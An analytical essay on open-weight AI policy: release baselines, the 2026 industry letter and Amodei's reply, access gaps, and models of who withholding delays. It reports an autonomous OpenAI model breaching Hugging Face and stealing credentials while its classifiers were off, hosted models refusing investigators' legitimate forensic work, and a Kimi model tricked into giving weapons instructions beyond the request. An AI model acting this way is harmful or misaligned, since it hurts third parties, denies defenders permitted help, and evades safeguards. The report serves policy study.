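Open weights make this worse because their baseline can only rise. If a provider withdraws a dangerous hosted model, the next developer can no longer cite it as something people already have. An open-weight model stays available, so developers can use it to justify every later release that is only slightly more capable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore advises against making an open-weight release depend on comparison with earlier ones. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine, would avoid this problem, but it would overstate how much harm a developer could prevent by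 withholding a model when similar ones were already public.

A comparison that is sound on release day can become outdated. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model after any material change to its training, tools or form of release. They want the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

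These questions became a public dispute in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, which joined late.

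Much of the letter is about the familiar economic benefits of open weights, such as cheaper access and control over data. The signatories add that competition lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI more widely.

The signatories also argue on safety grounds that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that more outsiders can find and fix flaws when they can examine the weights. They add that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

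Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. In a reply Anthropic published a few days later, he wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would achieve little because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate businesses.

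Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Nobody can withdraw open weights after discovering such a danger. He therefore wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He also supports tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

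Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and several other signatories rent out computers or host such models. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not make either side wrong.

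Neither side wants a ban, and both accept that a developer loses control of published weights. They differ mainly on whether to act before or after somebody demonstrates harm. Waiting, like prosecution, works far better for fraud than for an engineered virus. But testing before release protects only against models whose developers take part, and Amodei concedes that such testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

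### Countries outside the vetted group

Limits on access also affect who can defend themselves and who must depend on others. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 such cloud regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States also has about three quarters of the computing performance in large AI clusters. A country without this hardware cannot train a leading model, but it can adapt a small open-weight one and run it on ordinary servers. If it loses access to open-weight models, it must send its data to a foreign provider or go without.

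The falling cost of running models weakens this argument somewhat. The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Gomes replies that a cheap hosted service doesn't remove the dependence, because a foreign company still handles the data and sets the terms.

The problem is most acute in security. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that no African institution was in the vetted group with access to Claude Mythos Preview, and that no African government could change this. When similar models spread, attackers may benefit before defenders with few resources do. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries but did not name them, so it is unclear whether African institutions were still excluded.

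Restrictions can also push users from one country's models to another's. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that stopping American developers from publishing weights would not slow China and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models. This seems likely, given how popular those models already are. But the developer's nationality matters less for oversight than for trade, because neither American nor Chinese developers can see how people use models on their own computers.

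### Whether the worst incidents will start inside laboratories

The programmer antirez, who created the database software Redis, replied to Amodei that open-weight models are the mildest of AI's serious risks. He thinks the first serious incident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff test a new model or make a mistake with it. He adds that one person with access could leak a closed model, since it is only a few terabytes of data. He argues that open models are safer because they come out after testing and after similar models have been available for some time.

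Limits on publication do nothing to prevent leaks, which are a real danger. But a thief may keep a stolen model secret, whereas a published model is available to everyone at once. The claim about testing is also too generous, since most developers of open-weight models have not published tests of what their models can do after harmful fine-tuning. Moonshot released K3's weights only 11 days after the hosted version became available.

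The best evidence for antirez's main claim is an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The AI system then stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no tampering with the public models on its site.

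At first, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out complex attacks, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. A later investigation identified a research model available only inside OpenAI as the main cause. Neither open weights nor ordinary customers' access played any known part in the attack.

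### Closed models refused to help the investigators

Hugging Face's response is also the clearest test of the letter's claim that defenders need open models. The investigators had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and first tried to reconstruct what had happened using leading hosted models. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

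The team switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials in the records also never left the company.

This supports the letter's claim in one important situation. Safeguards on hosted models can block a defender's work during an emergency, and running a model on the defender's own machines avoids that problem. But Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run one, which a small hospital might not. Its business is also built around open models, though it said the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted ones. It advised having a capable private model ready before an attack.

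Providers could also offer such a model without publishing its weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, suggests an emergency mode for identified investigators that would limit each authorisation to one case and record everything they do. A trusted-access programme might also work if the investigators had joined before the attack. Either would preserve more oversight than a public release, but the investigators would still have to send sensitive evidence to the provider unless it let them run the model themselves.

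We cannot infer from the incident how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work. Commey notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so we also do not know how much GLM-5.2 contributed compared with the team's skill.

### Who a restriction delays

Commey uses a mathematical model to work out when withholding weights helps defenders. Well-funded attackers may steal a model, distil one or use a foreign equivalent, while a small company's security team may have none of these options. If *λ* is the yearly rate at which a group finds a substitute, and *q* is how useful the model is to that group, publishing the weights increases the group's expected ability after *t* years by

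*q* × e^(−*λt*)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for well-funded attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both (*q* = 1), the gain after one year is e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 for attackers and e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 for defenders. Release helps defenders more because they would otherwise have waited longer. But an amateur attacker with no other source gains the full 1. The case for restriction therefore depends heavily on how many amateurs there are and how much damage they could do.

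A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This gives them a useful head start only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With defenders who deploy at a rate *μ* and a delay of *τ* years, the probability is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Suppose the delay is four months and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year. Defenders who take five months on average to deploy (*μ* = 2.5) succeed about half the time. Defenders who take two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) succeed about 13% of the time, so the delay gives them little protection.

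Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change considerably with the range of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the most important ones, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and how many people would attack only if a model were public.

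### What early access did for software companies

Project Glasswing provides some data on giving defenders a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded.

The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the programme.

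The share fell because the company disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the company then discloses 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.6%. The unchanged number is good evidence that publishing more flaws did not give attackers more opportunities. It is weaker evidence that the programme prevented attacks, though attacks might have increased without it.

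Displacement helped defenders in this case. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos and now had to compete with companies that did. Researchers who had previously worked only on these companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products, so some of the benefit reached companies outside the programme.

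Mosk's results support controlled access for a limited period, at least for large companies that can fix their own software. They do not show whether wider access would have protected more people. Chinese companies could still use other AI models, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos over those models. It also cannot show whether customers installed the fixes.

### Evidence on attackers

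The evidence that criminals use open models is strongest for sexual images, where researchers have found thousands of models made to produce them. The evidence for terrorism is much weaker. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center argues that many of the threats people expect from AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable, adaptable technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

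Tests show what attackers could ask for but not what they actually do. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of a Kimi model by convincing it that it was in a test environment. The model then produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents, along with further plans that the testers had not requested. Whether a novice could have followed the instructions successfully is a separate question that matters more for estimating the danger.

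Government testers nevertheless treat a major attack as a credible possibility. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one, and makes nine predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI may occur. A real attack could prove these predictions wrong, but until then they are informed judgements, not evidence that such an attack is likely.

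Terrorists prefer cheap and reliable tools, and a free model on a laptop is cheap, private and easy to adapt. A group that wants propaganda therefore has little reason to use a monitored service, and stricter rules there would hardly affect it. A biological attack, however, needs expertise that such a group usually lacks. A model that supplied this expertise would be a much larger change than one that wrote better propaganda, and keeping that knowledge out of published model weights would matter even if the group never used a hosted model.
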